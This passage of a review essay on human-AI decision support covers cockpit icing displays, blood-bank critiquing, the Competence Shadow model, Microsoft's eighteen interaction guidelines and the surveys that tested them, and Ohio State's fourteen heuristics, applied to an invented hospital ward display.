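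The planning tool, which ran on a Macintosh, is obsolete. A modern tool could account for uncertainty in the forecast, but it would still have gaps that its designers hadn't anticipated, and the person using it would still see a finished route before looking closely at the weather.

### Showing the ice or giving the order

A program can also help without proposing an answer. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested this using the problem of ice forming on an aircraft during its approach to landing. If ice on the wing makes it stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If ice on the tailplane makes the nose drop suddenly, the pilot should pull back and raise the flaps. The right response to one can make the other worse, and the pilot has little time to work out which it is.

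Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed information about the ice, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The researchers made the information accurate on some approaches and inaccurate on others.

Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots using either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The drop was larger with the command display, and also larger when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

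A likely reason is that a pilot can check a statement about ice against how the aircraft is behaving. An instruction to pull back also implies a diagnosis, but the pilot has to infer it before checking it. This fits the evidence from Onnasch's meta-analysis that automation becomes riskier once it selects actions. It also fits a newer guideline, "minimum viable technology assertiveness", in Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, where assertiveness means how strongly a system pushes its output on the user.

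The result doesn't justify removing commands everywhere. An airliner's terrain warning is a command to pull up because the crew may have only seconds, and a pilot who stops to interpret a map might hit the mountain. The status display could also do harm, because it showed a machine's diagnosis, and pilots who believed a wrong diagnosis flew worse than pilots without any aid.

### Letting the technologist go first

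A third option is for the program to wait until the person has done some work, then point out possible mistakes in the partial or finished solution. Researchers call such a program a critiquing system, or critic. It can be useful even when its knowledge is too limited to solve the whole problem, because it only has to recognise certain errors.

Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and their colleagues built a critiquing system for blood banks. Some patients carry antibodies that attack red cells from certain donors. To identify them, a medical technologist tests the patient's blood against sample cells with known markers, then rules antibodies out from the pattern of reactions. One antibody can hide another, and missing one can lead to a dangerous transfusion. Technologists did the analysis themselves on an on-screen version of their usual worksheet, and the program interrupted when a step conflicted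 with its rules, for example when they ruled out an antibody on weak evidence.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared technologists who received these critiques with a group without decision support. Across four cases, the group with critiques had a significantly lower rate of misdiagnosis. The fuller account, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, followed in 1999. One of the cases was beyond the program's knowledge, but the technologists with critiques still did no worse on it than the others.

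The blood-bank study showed that critiques were better than no help at all. It didn't compare them with recommendations, so even alongside the flight-planning study, it doesn't show that critiquing works better than recommending. A version of the same program that recommended an antibody at the start might have done as well on the cases it could handle.

Part of the case for critiquing is that the technologist has to look at the reactions before getting any advice, just as the sketching pilots had to look closely at the storm. A critique of one step is also easier to check than a complete answer. If the program flags a reaction as too weak to rule out an antibody, the technologist can look at that reaction again.

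Critiquing also has weaknesses. The advice comes after the person has spent time on an answer and may want to defend it. If a critic never comments on a certain kind of error, the user may think the work is sound. A critic can also improve a plan only if it can compare it with a better one. For a pilot who had sketched a southern route around the second storm, the critic would have needed to calculate the northern route as well, which amounts to making a recommendation after the pilot has sketched a route.

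### A formula for drafting and reviewing

Engineers now face the same choice when they use language models to look for hazards in a new robot or vehicle. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models four ways of combining an engineer and an AI system. It defines quality as the share of real hazards that the final analysis contains. The "shadow" is the AI's effect on what the engineer fails to consider.

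| Arrangement | Quality in the worked examples |
|---|---|
| AI drafts the analysis, engineer reviews it | 68% |
| AI and engineers work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI handles formatting and paperwork | 84% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

An engineer working alone finds 85% in these examples. The top row of the table resembles the automatic flight planner, and the bottom row resembles a critic.

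For the top row, with one reviewer, the formula is

quality = A + (1 − A) × S × H

*A* is the share of hazards the AI finds, and *H* is the share the engineer would find alone. *S* is how much of the engineer's normal ability remains after reading the AI's draft. Siddique calculates *S* by multiplying four fractions. The draft narrows the kinds of hazard the engineer thinks of (0.8). Checking the draft leaves only a small part of the effort for independent searching (0.3). The engineer drops some findings because the AI didn't list them (0.7). Managers shorten the schedule because the draft arrived quickly (0.6). The product is about 0.1.

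Suppose there are 100 hazards. The AI finds 65 of them, and the engineer alone would find 85. The AI's draft leaves 35 to find. An engineer at full ability would find about 30 of those, but one working at a tenth of that ability would find about 3. The final list would then have 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found without the AI.

Siddique acknowledges that none of these fractions comes from measurements of safety engineers, calls them illustrative, and notes that no standard method exists for measuring them. The 68% therefore rests on assumptions, and evidence could change it substantially. The formula also assumes that engineers find the hazards the AI missed as easily as they find the others, but some of the missed hazards are probably hard for everyone to find. It also ignores false hazards, which take up engineers' time.

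The paper also miscalculates the minimum share of hazards the AI would have to find for the drafting arrangement to match the engineer alone. The correct threshold is about 84%, not 74%, since putting 0.74 into the formula gives a quality of only 76%. On these assumptions, the case against AI drafts is stronger than the paper makes it.

The comparisons between arrangements are less fair than the table suggests. The 88% for separate work comes from three engineers, while the 68% comes from one. With one engineer, separate work gives 84%, slightly worse than the engineer alone. The 90% in the bottom row assumes the engineer keeps the full schedule, whereas the drafting arrangement loses 40% of the time. If managers make the same cut in both, the scores are 67% and 68%, and the advantage of having the engineer go first disappears. I'd

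 treat that as the model's most useful warning, since a company could adopt the better order of work and lose the benefit by cutting the engineers' time.

The paper's formula contradicts its largest claim, that an AI tool's effect on quality depends entirely on how people use it and not on how capable it is. Under the formula, if the AI finds 95% of hazards, the drafting arrangement scores over 95% even with the shadow at full strength.

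### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can get part of the benefit of critiquing much more simply by requiring the person to enter an answer before the AI's answer appears. Experimenters have tested this directly, mostly with non-experts.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make meals healthier by swapping ingredients, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with immediate display, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

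In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Participants saw a supposed AI's verdict either before or after making their own judgment. Wrong verdicts reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw the verdict first.

Both experiments support the rule for cases where the AI is wrong. Its effect when the AI is right matters just as much, and a small study of professionals is less encouraging on that point. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated its advice as less useful.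 Committing to an answer seems to have made them harder to persuade in general, which protects against bad advice but also makes people more likely to reject good advice.

How much this matters depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in 90% of cases, a loss of one percentage point in *k* cancels a gain of nine points in *r*. Answering first could therefore lower average accuracy while making the pair safer, if the mistakes it prevents are much more harmful than those it causes.

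The rule also doesn't eliminate over-reliance. In the studies that Campagner and colleagues gathered, all the clinicians answered first, and the AI's errors still misled some of them. Later trials with doctors and language models also varied the order of work.

A compulsory wait takes time, but the radiologists who answered first spent no longer on the task than the others, because they had to read the X-ray anyway. Answering first would probably add more time where people use the AI to avoid doing the analysis at all, and those users are also the most likely to resent the extra step. A busy person can also type a placeholder to get to the AI's answer, so a hospital or company that adopts the rule should check whether the first answers are any better than guesses.

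## Microsoft's eighteen guidelines and the tests made of them

The experiments with pilots, blood-bank staff and radiologists each tested one design choice in one kind of work. Most teams that add AI to a product will never run such experiments and need general advice they can use soon. By 2019, plenty of this advice was scattered across research papers, company documents and blog posts. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed it into eighteen short rules for any product in which people deal directly with AI. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Microsoft.

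### From 168 recommendations to eighteen

The team first collected 168 recommendations from academic papers, public articles and industry sources, including complaints from Microsoft's customers. Three members sorted these into 35 groups. They kept 20 of the groups, dropping those that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product (making clear that a bot isn't human) or equally true of ordinary software.

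Next, eleven members of the team each spent an hour looking for places where AI products followed or broke the 20 draft guidelines. They covered 13 products and features. They merged guidelines that overlapped, split those that combined several instructions, and removed some that they found in hardly any product. Eighteen remained, each a short instruction beginning with a verb.

For the main study, the team recruited 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners through mailing lists at a large software company. Eleven were interns from universities. Each participant spent about an hour examining one feature of a popular product, from a set of 20 products in ten categories such as email, web search and music. For each guideline, participants looked for examples of the product following or breaking the guideline, or explained why it didn't apply. After the team removed duplicates and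 misunderstandings, 785 responses remained: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral examples and 106 cases where the guideline did not apply.

The practitioners had confused some guidelines with each other, so the team reworded nine. Eleven experienced designers and researchers from the same company then compared the old and new wordings. For eight of the nine, most preferred the new wording, though five people still found it hard to tell guideline 1 from guideline 2.

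The examples in this table are ones that the practitioners rated as clear applications.

| When | Guideline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At first use | 1. Make clear what the system can do | An activity tracker lists everything it measures |
| | 2. Make clear how well it can do it | A music app introduces songs with "we think you'll like" |
| During use | 3. Time services based on context | Directions keep pace with the user's location |
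| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | A search for a film brings up today's local showings |
| | 5. Match relevant social norms | A voice assistant speaks semi-formally |
| | 6. Mitigate social biases | Autocomplete offers both "him" and "her" |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | A spoken command starts the assistant |
| | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Shoppers can scroll past recommendations |
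| | 9. Support efficient correction | A tap opens a new reminder for editing |
| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Autocomplete offers three or four words instead of inserting one |
| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | A navigation app labels its route the fastest |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | A search engine can tell who "he" is from the previous search |
| | 13. Learn from user behaviour | Adding a song changes the recommendations |
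| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | One list of songs changes while another stays put |
| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Users can mark a single email as important |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | A social network explains that hiding an advert affects later ones |
| | 17. Provide global controls | Users choose whether a photo app can use their location history |
| | 18. Notify users about changes | A pop-up announces a new feature |

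The filtering affected two of the 20 draft guidelines that matter for safety, which were to tell the user when to take control and to fall back to a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either, decided that both were instances of guideline 10, and removed them as separate items. It also dropped the advice to be especially conservative at the beginning, because nobody could see it at work in an interface. These decisions were reasonable for consumer products such as online shops, which have little to hand over to a person. In a cockpit, though, telling the pilot to take over is one of the most important things the automation does. Looking for examples in existing products favours advice that suits those products, some of which, such as song recommenders, do no harm when they make mistakes. Amershi and colleagues expected that partly automated cars, robot-assisted surgery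 and financial systems might need guidelines of their own.

### The guidelines that matter most for safety

People need to know a system's limits before they can decide which of its answers to check. Guidelines 1 and 2 address this need, and the practitioners found many violations of guideline 2. One practitioner complained that a navigation app gave arrival times without showing how accurate they were.

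Guideline 2 is about how often the AI makes mistakes. Knowing this helps people decide whether to use the system, but it helps little in deciding which answers to reject. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, and a user who knows this reverses one answer in ten at random. Out of 1,000 answers, the user accepts 900, of which 810 are right, and reverses 100, of which only 10 were wrong. This leaves 82% of the final answers right, fewer than if the user had accepted everything. To do better, the user needs to know which answers are doubtful. The car shoppers had this information when colours marked the figures most likely to be wrong.

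Easy dismissal and easy correction make an error easier to fix once somebody has noticed it, but they don't help people notice it. People can also dismiss good advice just as easily. A shopper loses little by scrolling past a useful recommendation, but a nurse who can clear a warning with one tap may clear a correct one without reading it. The effort needed to dismiss a warning should therefore depend on how much harm would result from missing it.

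Under guideline 10, a system in doubt should ask the user or do less. *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, Microsoft's 2019 announcement, gives the example of AutoReplace in Word, which shows several options when it is uncertain of a correction. This only works if the software can detect its own uncertainty. The flight planner that sent pilots between two thunderstorms treated the forecast as certain, so nothing would have prompted it to ask or do less. The guideline's official description is also narrower than its title. It covers only uncertainty about the user's goals, and the flight planner's error was about the weather rather than the goal.

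Under Guideline 11, an AI system should explain its answers so that people can check the reasoning behind them. This was among the guidelines that products broke most often. One navigation app, for example, labelled its route the best without giving any criteria. Amershi and colleagues point out that companies sometimes have a reason not to explain, since website owners could exploit a search engine that explained its rankings. The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues also differed on whether explanations help.

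Cautious updating matters because people who use a system for months learn where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge useless. For example, if an AI makes 100 errors in a thousand cases, all of a familiar kind, its users might catch 80 of them. If a new version makes only 50 errors, but of an unfamiliar kind, users might catch only 10. The number of uncaught errors would then double from 20 to 40, even though the AI makes half as many errors. Guideline 14 recommends limiting disruptive changes to the AI's behaviour, which could cover this kind of update. But a designer who thinks mainly of the interface could keep every menu in place and still release the new version without warning users.

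### Asking users to compare two descriptions

The 2019 study relied on the judgment of professionals, while *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ordinary users. Two of its four researchers, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Saleema Amershi, had also worked on the guidelines. In a factorial survey, people read short descriptions of a situation in which researchers systematically vary one or more factors, so the researchers don't need to build a working product for every combination.

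Each guideline had its own survey with a 2 × 2 design. The first factor was whether the product followed or broke the guideline, and every participant read about both versions. The second was how well the AI performed. About half of the participants read that both products made some mistakes but worked well most of the time, and the rest read that both only sometimes worked well. The products were fictional office programs called Kelso and Ione, and the researchers assigned the names at random.

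After reading each description, participants rated the product on 13 seven-point scales, including how in control they would feel, how much they would trust it, how useful it seemed and whether they would use it. Then they saw the two descriptions side by side, chose the product they preferred and explained why.

Li and colleagues recruited 1,300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They discarded the surveys for guidelines 2 and 16 because the descriptions did not convey the intended difference. They also excluded 112 participants in the other surveys who failed an attention check. That left 1,043 people, between 60 and 69 for each guideline. Of these, 87% preferred the product that followed the guideline.

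The table below gives the results for the guidelines discussed above, apart from guideline 2. The last column gives the effect size, which is roughly the share of the variation in a rating that following the guideline explains. Li and colleagues treat 0.02 as small, 0.13 as medium and 0.26 as large.

| Guideline | Difference between the two products | Preferred the one that followed it | Example of an effect on ratings |
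|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What it can do | A presentation coach lists what it gives feedback on, or just promises to improve the user's style | 86% | None statistically significant |
| 8. Dismissal | Slide suggestions come with or without a button to dismiss them | 92% | Feeling in control, 0.23 |
| 9. Correction | The user can or can't change a suggested layout | 93% | Feeling in control, 0.32 |
| 10. Doubt | Autocomplete offers several words when unsure, or inserts its best guess | 94% | Feeling in control, 0.20 |
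| 11. Explanation | A spreadsheet does or doesn't offer an explanation of its suggested charts | 98% | Perceived performance, 0.15 |
| 14. Updating | The program adapts part of its menu, or all of it | 81% | Feeling in control, 0.09 |

Guideline 6, on social biases, also had large effects. Only one of the two search engines included women and people of colour in its pictures of chief executives and doctors. Following the guideline had an effect of 0.30 on trust. Preference was narrowest for guideline 4, at 61%. In that test, one program chose definitions of acronyms to suit the user's workplace, and some participants worried that it would hide other possible meanings or give wrong ones.

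Li and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the guidelines, because each survey described a different feature. The contrasts also differed in strength. People predictably prefer having a button to dismiss suggestions over not having one, and a subtler difference might have produced a much smaller preference.

The failed survey for guideline 2 is more informative than some of the successful ones. One program introduced its suggestions as designs the user "might like", and the other as designs the user "will like". Of the 60 participants who passed the attention check, 22 couldn't distinguish the two descriptions, and another 20 noticed the different word but didn't take it as a sign of how well the program might perform. Yet in the 2019 study, a practitioner had rated very similar wording, "we think you'll like", as a clear application of this guideline. A professional can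 therefore judge that a product follows the guideline while most of its users learn nothing about its reliability. The coloured figures in the car experiment applied the same guideline and did help people, so how a designer applies it may matter more than whether the product nominally complies.

### When the AI performed badly

If the guidelines protect people from a bad AI, following them should make more difference when the AI performs worse. Li and colleagues report such a pattern for three guidelines:

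- *Explanations (11).* Offering one did more for trust, and did more to reduce the expectation of harm, when the AI performed worse.
- *Learning from the user (13).* It did more for people's sense of security and their intention to use the product.
- *Asking for feedback (15).* The AI's performance changed the guideline's effect on how reliable the product seemed and how inadequate people felt.

Only the effects for guideline 13 reached the threshold for a small effect.

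Even these results may be due to chance. With 16 guidelines and 13 ratings, there were 208 possible effects of the AI's performance. Six had a p-value below 0.05, but about ten would be expected to if performance made no difference. The paper describes the six p-values as adjusted for multiple comparisons, but they match the unadjusted values for the test statistics it reports. Adjusting for the 13 ratings in each survey would leave none of the six significant.

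The surveys also provide weak evidence on whether the guidelines help more when the AI performs badly. The descriptions of the two performance levels differed by only a few words, and no participant experienced a mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence cannot reproduce the frustration of using a product that keeps going wrong.

### Preference and safety can pull apart

The studies are decent evidence that practitioners can understand most of the guidelines and find them relevant to many consumer products, and that users like the results. Of the five kinds of evidence, they provide expert agreement and user ratings. Neither study measured whether people make fewer harmful errors. The survey participants didn't use a product, so they had no chance to accept or catch a wrong answer. Li and colleagues say they were studying users' perceptions and preferences, and they cite separate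 research on whether particular guidelines work.

For guideline 11, participants were told only that an explanation was available, not what it contained. Their trust still rose, with an effect of 0.14. An empty or misleading explanation might also have raised it, and Li and colleagues warn that this could lead people to trust a system too much. In the earlier arithmetic, extra trust that is unrelated to whether the answer is right would tend to raise *k* and lower *r*.

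Tone had a similar effect on some people. For guideline 5, one document editor politely suggested changes and the other told users they had made a mistake. Most participants preferred the polite one, but 13 liked the blunt tone. One said the blunt editor's confidence would make them trust it more than they trusted themselves.

Another participant preferred an email program without the settings that guideline 17 recommends. Without a promise that messages from important contacts would be sorted correctly, this participant expected the program to fail and would watch it more closely. This is only one person's comment, but it illustrates how a feature that most users like could make some of them less careful. Conversely, in the meal-planning experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

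To find out whether a guideline makes people safer, researchers would have to test it on cases that the AI gets wrong. They would also have to test it in a particular product, since the result might depend on how the designers applied the guideline.

### The case for general guidelines

Such an experiment needs a working system, and by then the team has made many of the important decisions. A team can check a sketch against a general guideline. Checking existing products this way is also cheap. The 49 practitioners in the 2019 study received gift cards worth at most $70 each, less than $3,500 in total, and found 277 violations in popular products. Some, such as a missing explanation or an option that users can't change, are obvious enough that no team should need an experiment to justify fixing them.

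Starting early also affects what designers can build. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* reports that teams often discovered problems with human-AI interaction late, when fixing them usually costs more. The guidelines can affect what data a team collects and how it trains the model. For example, software can't narrow its service when in doubt unless engineers have given it a usable measure of uncertainty.

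This is a good argument for using the guidelines, though inspection is weakest on some of those that matter most for safety. The practitioners reported no examples of guideline 10 in the two social networks and none of guideline 14 in the two activity trackers, despite the paper's claim that every guideline turned up in every category. Some said they couldn't judge these guidelines in one session or without knowing how the AI worked. An hour with a product is enough to find a missing button, but probably not to learn how the AI behaves when it is unsure or after an update.

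### Google, Apple and Microsoft's current toolkit

Google and Apple published their own guidance at about the same time. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared the three companies' guidelines as they then stood.

| | Guidelines | Main emphasis | Evidence disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18 | Users' expectations and understanding of the system | The full process, including the study with practitioners |
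| Google | 113 | More on training data and models than the others | References to academic research, and a general statement that it drew on work by product teams |
| Apple | 59 | Smooth use, including preventing errors and showing confidence | No references or data |

Google's guidelines address the model itself, which fills a gap in Microsoft's list. Microsoft's list leaves out most advice that an inspector can't check by looking at the interface. For example, the combined collection advises weighing missed cases against false alarms when training a model. In a medical warning system, that tradeoff could matter more than anything in the interface.

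Microsoft disclosed much more than the others about how it developed its guidelines. Outsiders can see that the practitioners tested consumer products and that the team dropped advice about handing over control, though this openness doesn't show that Microsoft's advice is better. Readers of Apple's guidance had no comparable way to find out what its designers had considered and rejected.

Microsoft's current web page, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, calls the eighteen guidelines "evidence-based best practices". That is fair if "evidence" means earlier research and the opinions of practitioners and users. But a reader could easily take it to mean that products following the guidelines cause fewer accidents, which neither the 2019 study nor the surveys tested. Microsoft was more cautious in its 2019 announcement, where it said that it did not intend the guidelines as a simple checklist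 and that high-stakes uses might call for modified versions.

Microsoft now presents the guidelines as part of a set of tools called the HAX Toolkit. Its *Design Library overview* (2023) describes a searchable collection of examples and common ways to apply each guideline, including in generative AI products. A workbook helps designers, engineers and managers decide early on which guidelines to apply. A "playbook" helps teams explore common failures in software that handles ordinary language before they build the product. A team could also show these simulated failures to users and count how many the users catch.

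## Fourteen heuristics for joint work in safety-critical settings

Microsoft's team developed its guidelines using consumer products, so they leave gaps for safety-critical settings such as hospitals and cockpits. Jalaeian and colleagues, three engineers at Ohio State University, published fourteen heuristics for these settings in December 2025, with US Air Force funding. They intend the heuristics to supplement ordinary usability rules.

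### When an easy product is still unsafe

Usability rules deal mainly with how a product responds to a user's actions, such as giving a clear and prompt response when the user presses a button. Jalaeian and colleagues accept these rules but argue that they are of little use once the machine also helps interpret the situation.

Hospital software that sorts patients by risk might have large text, respond instantly to every click, and take a nurse five minutes to learn. It could pass a usability inspection and still put a dying patient at the bottom of the list, with nothing on the screen to make anyone doubt the ranking. Ease of use might even make this worse, because people accept a clear label quickly.

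The alternative is to design the machine as a member of a team. This idea goes back at least to *Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (2004), which describes a shift in research from making software agents more autonomous to working out what joint activity requires. People in teams constantly let each other know what they have noticed and understood, as when a pilot says "roger", but software does this only if somebody builds it in.

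Jalaeian and colleagues organise their heuristics around five things a team has to do:

- *Event detection* is noticing that something has changed, such as a patient's heart rate.
- *Sensemaking* is working out what the change means. It might be bleeding, pain or a loose sensor.
- *Adaptability* is changing what you do as the situation changes.
- *Perspective-shifting* is looking at the situation in different ways, for example by moving between the whole ward and one patient's chart.
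- *Coordination* is keeping the work of people and machines in step.

| Function | Heuristic | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Event detection | 1. Identifiable and distinguishable signals | Important signals stand out, and users can tell them apart |
| | 2. Emergent patterns | The layout gives normal and abnormal events different visible shapes |
| Sensemaking | 3. Display dimensions matching real-world complexity and uncertainty | Simple situations get numbers or icons, and uncertain ones get graphs that stay on the screen |
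| | 4. Data in context | A reading appears with its past values, expected values and related data |
| Adaptability | 5. Minimum viable technology assertiveness | The software pushes its output no harder than the job requires |
| | 6. Defer to people | Users can take full control, and the output does not sway them too much |
| | 7. Modulating involvement | Users have the means and the time to do more or less of the work themselves |
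| Perspective-shifting | 8. Big picture and details | The overview and the data behind it appear together |
| | 9. Fluidly shifting across multiple perspectives | Users can change views without losing their place |
| Coordination | 10. Global explanations | Users can learn what data the system has, how it generally works and when it fails |
| | 11. Local explanations | Users can see why it produced this output in this case |
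| | 12. Clarity in modes and mode changes | Users can see which mode is on, what it does and what would change it |
| | 13. Predictable behaviour | Users can tell roughly what the system will do next |
| | 14. Conveying anomaly and misalignment | Users can see where the system has the situation wrong, even if the system can't detect this |

Some of these resemble Microsoft's guidelines, which also ask for explanations. The fourteenth has no close counterpart there.

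### A ward display that needs fixing

The fifth, sixth, seventh and fourteenth heuristics are easiest to understand on a particular design. Suppose that one nurse sits at a screen overnight and watches 30 patients on several wards. Software estimates each patient's risk of needing emergency care. In the first version of this invented display, the software does three things:

- It labels each patient as low, medium or high risk, and hides the charts of low-risk patients.
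- When a patient becomes high-risk, a warning fills the screen until the nurse completes a short form.
- It sets how often the ward staff check each patient. For low-risk patients it changes the checks from hourly to every four hours, and only a doctor can change them back.

One of the 30 patients had bowel surgery in the morning, and a blood test at noon was normal. It is 2 a.m., and he is bleeding internally. His heart rate has climbed from 72 to 102 over six hours. The software compares each reading with a fixed limit, 120 for heart rate, and treats the noon blood test as current. It labels him low-risk, so his chart is hidden and his next check is hours away. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and David Woods imagine a similar failure, in which a dashboard tags a patient as low-risk despite a slow rise in heart rate.

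### Minimum viable assertiveness

A system can be assertive without being highly automated. An alarm, for example, may make no decisions and still interrupt everyone in the room. Jalaeian and colleagues give a seven-step scale, shown here with examples from the ward.

| Step | What the software does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows nothing and does nothing | Staff read the instruments at the bedside |
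| Displaying | Shows data without marking any of it as important | A graph of heart rate |
| Highlighting | Draws attention to what it rates as important | A rising heart rate turns amber |
| Recommending | Makes a suggestion, filters the data or otherwise states an inference | The "low risk" label and the hidden chart |
| Interrupting | Stops the user's work until the user acknowledges it | A pop-up with an "OK" button |
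| Hard stop | Blocks all work until the user meets some condition | The form that fills the screen |
| Takeover | Acts without the user's input | The change to four-hourly checks |

The heuristic is to use the weakest step that will work, because a stronger one does more damage when it is wrong. This is probably the best supported of the four, since it draws on the experiments with in-flight icing and flight planning.

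A strong push can also cause problems when the software is working as intended. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Alerts and Dynamically Annotated Visualizations (DAVs)* (2015) notes that clinicians often ignore alerts in electronic health records because so many are false, they interrupt, and it is unclear what triggered them. Suppose the ward software fills the screen with a warning 40 times in a night and only four of the warnings matter. At two minutes per form, the nurse spends 72 minutes on false alarms and by morning is likely to be completing the forms without reading them.

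The redesign keeps all 30 charts visible. A reading turns amber when it moves away from that patient's usual level, so the bleeding man's heart rate now stands out. The redesign removes the form and the risk label, and the software no longer changes the schedule of checks. The label could return if a test shows that nurses miss too many patients without it. The pop-up stays for emergencies in which minutes count, such as a sudden fall in blood oxygen. Without it, the design would be "minimum" but not "viable", because an amber number is far too weak a signal for a patient who has stopped breathing.

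Highlighting isn't neutral either, because choosing what to colour is an inference. Jalaeian and colleagues class any software that filters information or makes an inference, including all AI, as at least moderately assertive. Once nurses learn that amber means trouble, they may take a chart without amber to mean the patient is fine.

### Deferring to people

The sixth heuristic is that users must be able to take full control of the system, and that its output must not overly influence their judgment. Jalaeian and colleagues use the 737 MAX to show what can happen when automation keeps acting against the people in charge.

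The first version of the ward display fails the first part because a nurse who is worried about a patient can't restore his hourly checks. In the redesign, she can set the schedule herself with one action, and the software can't reverse her change. It can still suggest longer gaps between checks for patients who seem stable.

The second part is harder to satisfy. A nurse who has read "low risk" is still allowed to disagree, but she may stop looking for reasons to. Jalaeian and colleagues ask for aids that help people break away from a misleading output, but they don't specify one for a case like this. If the hospital brings back the risk estimate, it could hide the estimate until the nurse has recorded her own level of concern. As the veterinary radiologists showed, this can make people reject good advice along with the bad. Recording a level of concern for 30 patients would also be slow,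 so the hospital might limit this step to charts the nurse has already decided to open.

### Having the time to intervene

Under the seventh heuristic, people must be able to increase and decrease their share of the work at the speed the job demands. This applies to their workload as well as the display. Jalaeian and colleagues add that people should be able to do the task, if necessary, without fully using the automation. Otherwise they will be held responsible for actions they had no real chance of controlling.

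The ward fails this badly. If it takes two minutes to read a chart properly, one round of 30 patients takes an hour. A nurse who tried to read every chart once an hour would have no time left to phone a doctor or deal with an emergency. She must therefore rely on the software to choose which charts she reads, whatever authority the hospital's policy gives her.

No change to the screen can fix this. With 15 patients, a round would take half of each hour, leaving her time for other work. The display can then help her leave the round and return to it. It could show how long ago a person last looked at each chart, let her pass patients to a colleague during an emergency, and list what changed while she was away.

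Halving the number of patients per nurse doubles the number of nurses needed, though, and the hospital may have bought the software so that one nurse could watch 30 people. A team that uses the heuristics only to review the screen will probably miss this conflict or notice it too late to act.

### Showing what the software can't detect

The fourteenth heuristic, unlike Microsoft's guideline on scaling back when in doubt, assumes that a system can't reliably tell when it has the situation wrong. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with mud on its sensors, which might mistake a clear road for one full of obstacles and may have no internal sign that anything is wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) puts this principle first in its account of the laboratory's preliminary list.

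According to Jalaeian and colleagues, the display must at a minimum show the state of the world, the system's interpretation of it, and how the two differ. Software can't show a mismatch it hasn't detected, so they recommend putting the output next to related information that lets a person spot the mismatch. They give the example of a marathon runner in hospital whose low resting heart rate keeps setting off an alarm. Showing the patient's normal resting rate next to the alarm makes it clear that the alarm is false.

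The bleeding man presents the reverse problem, a missing alarm. When the nurse opens his chart, the redesigned display shows:

- his heart rate over the past 12 hours, next to his usual rate
- the blood test, marked "14 hours old"
- information that the software doesn't use, such as a ward nurse's note that he looks pale
- the software's interpretation, "recovering normally", and the data it came from

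She can now see that "recovering normally" depends on an old test and doesn't fit the graph, and she can order a new test. A confidence score would not have helped her, because the software would have calculated it from the same noon result, and it might well have been 95%.

This step partly undoes the first one, because "recovering normally" is an inference much like the "low risk" label. Nurses must see the software's interpretation to check it, but seeing it may sway them. Placing it below the data, on a chart the nurse has chosen to open, is a compromise between the two heuristics.

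People also may not use such information when they have it. In Ohio State's experiment with nurses, explanatory data did little to counteract a wrong prediction. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe used a machine-learning decision aid for equipment maintenance to test whether disclosing more about its reasoning helped people judge if the factors it used, and the weight it gave them, matched stated best practice. They found no significant effects on people's estimates of the situation, reliance on the aid, trust, workload or self-confidence. A null result doesn't prove that disclosure is useless, particularly on a different task, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a nurse will notice the age of a blood test just because it is on the screen.

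### Showing everything to people with limited attention

The first heuristic is to provide all relevant signals, and the eighth is to organise data without reducing it. But the seventh is to limit people's workload. If each of the 30 patients has 12 readings, showing them all takes 360 graphs, too many for anyone to watch.

Jalaeian and colleagues would address this through layout. The display could draw each patient's 12 readings as a single shape that is round when every reading is at its usual level and lopsided when one isn't. The nurse would then scan 30 shapes for lopsided ones, with the numbers still available underneath. This works well for the readings, but the shape would leave out the ward nurse's note that the man looks pale, which only someone who opened his chart would see.

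Either the software or its designers must also decide what counts as relevant. If the software decides, it is filtering information and has all the risks of an assertive system. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical nuclear plant where an AI warning system filters out irrelevant alarms and mislabels a slow loss of coolant pressure as harmless. Designers would have to decide months ahead, without knowing anything about the patients on a given night.

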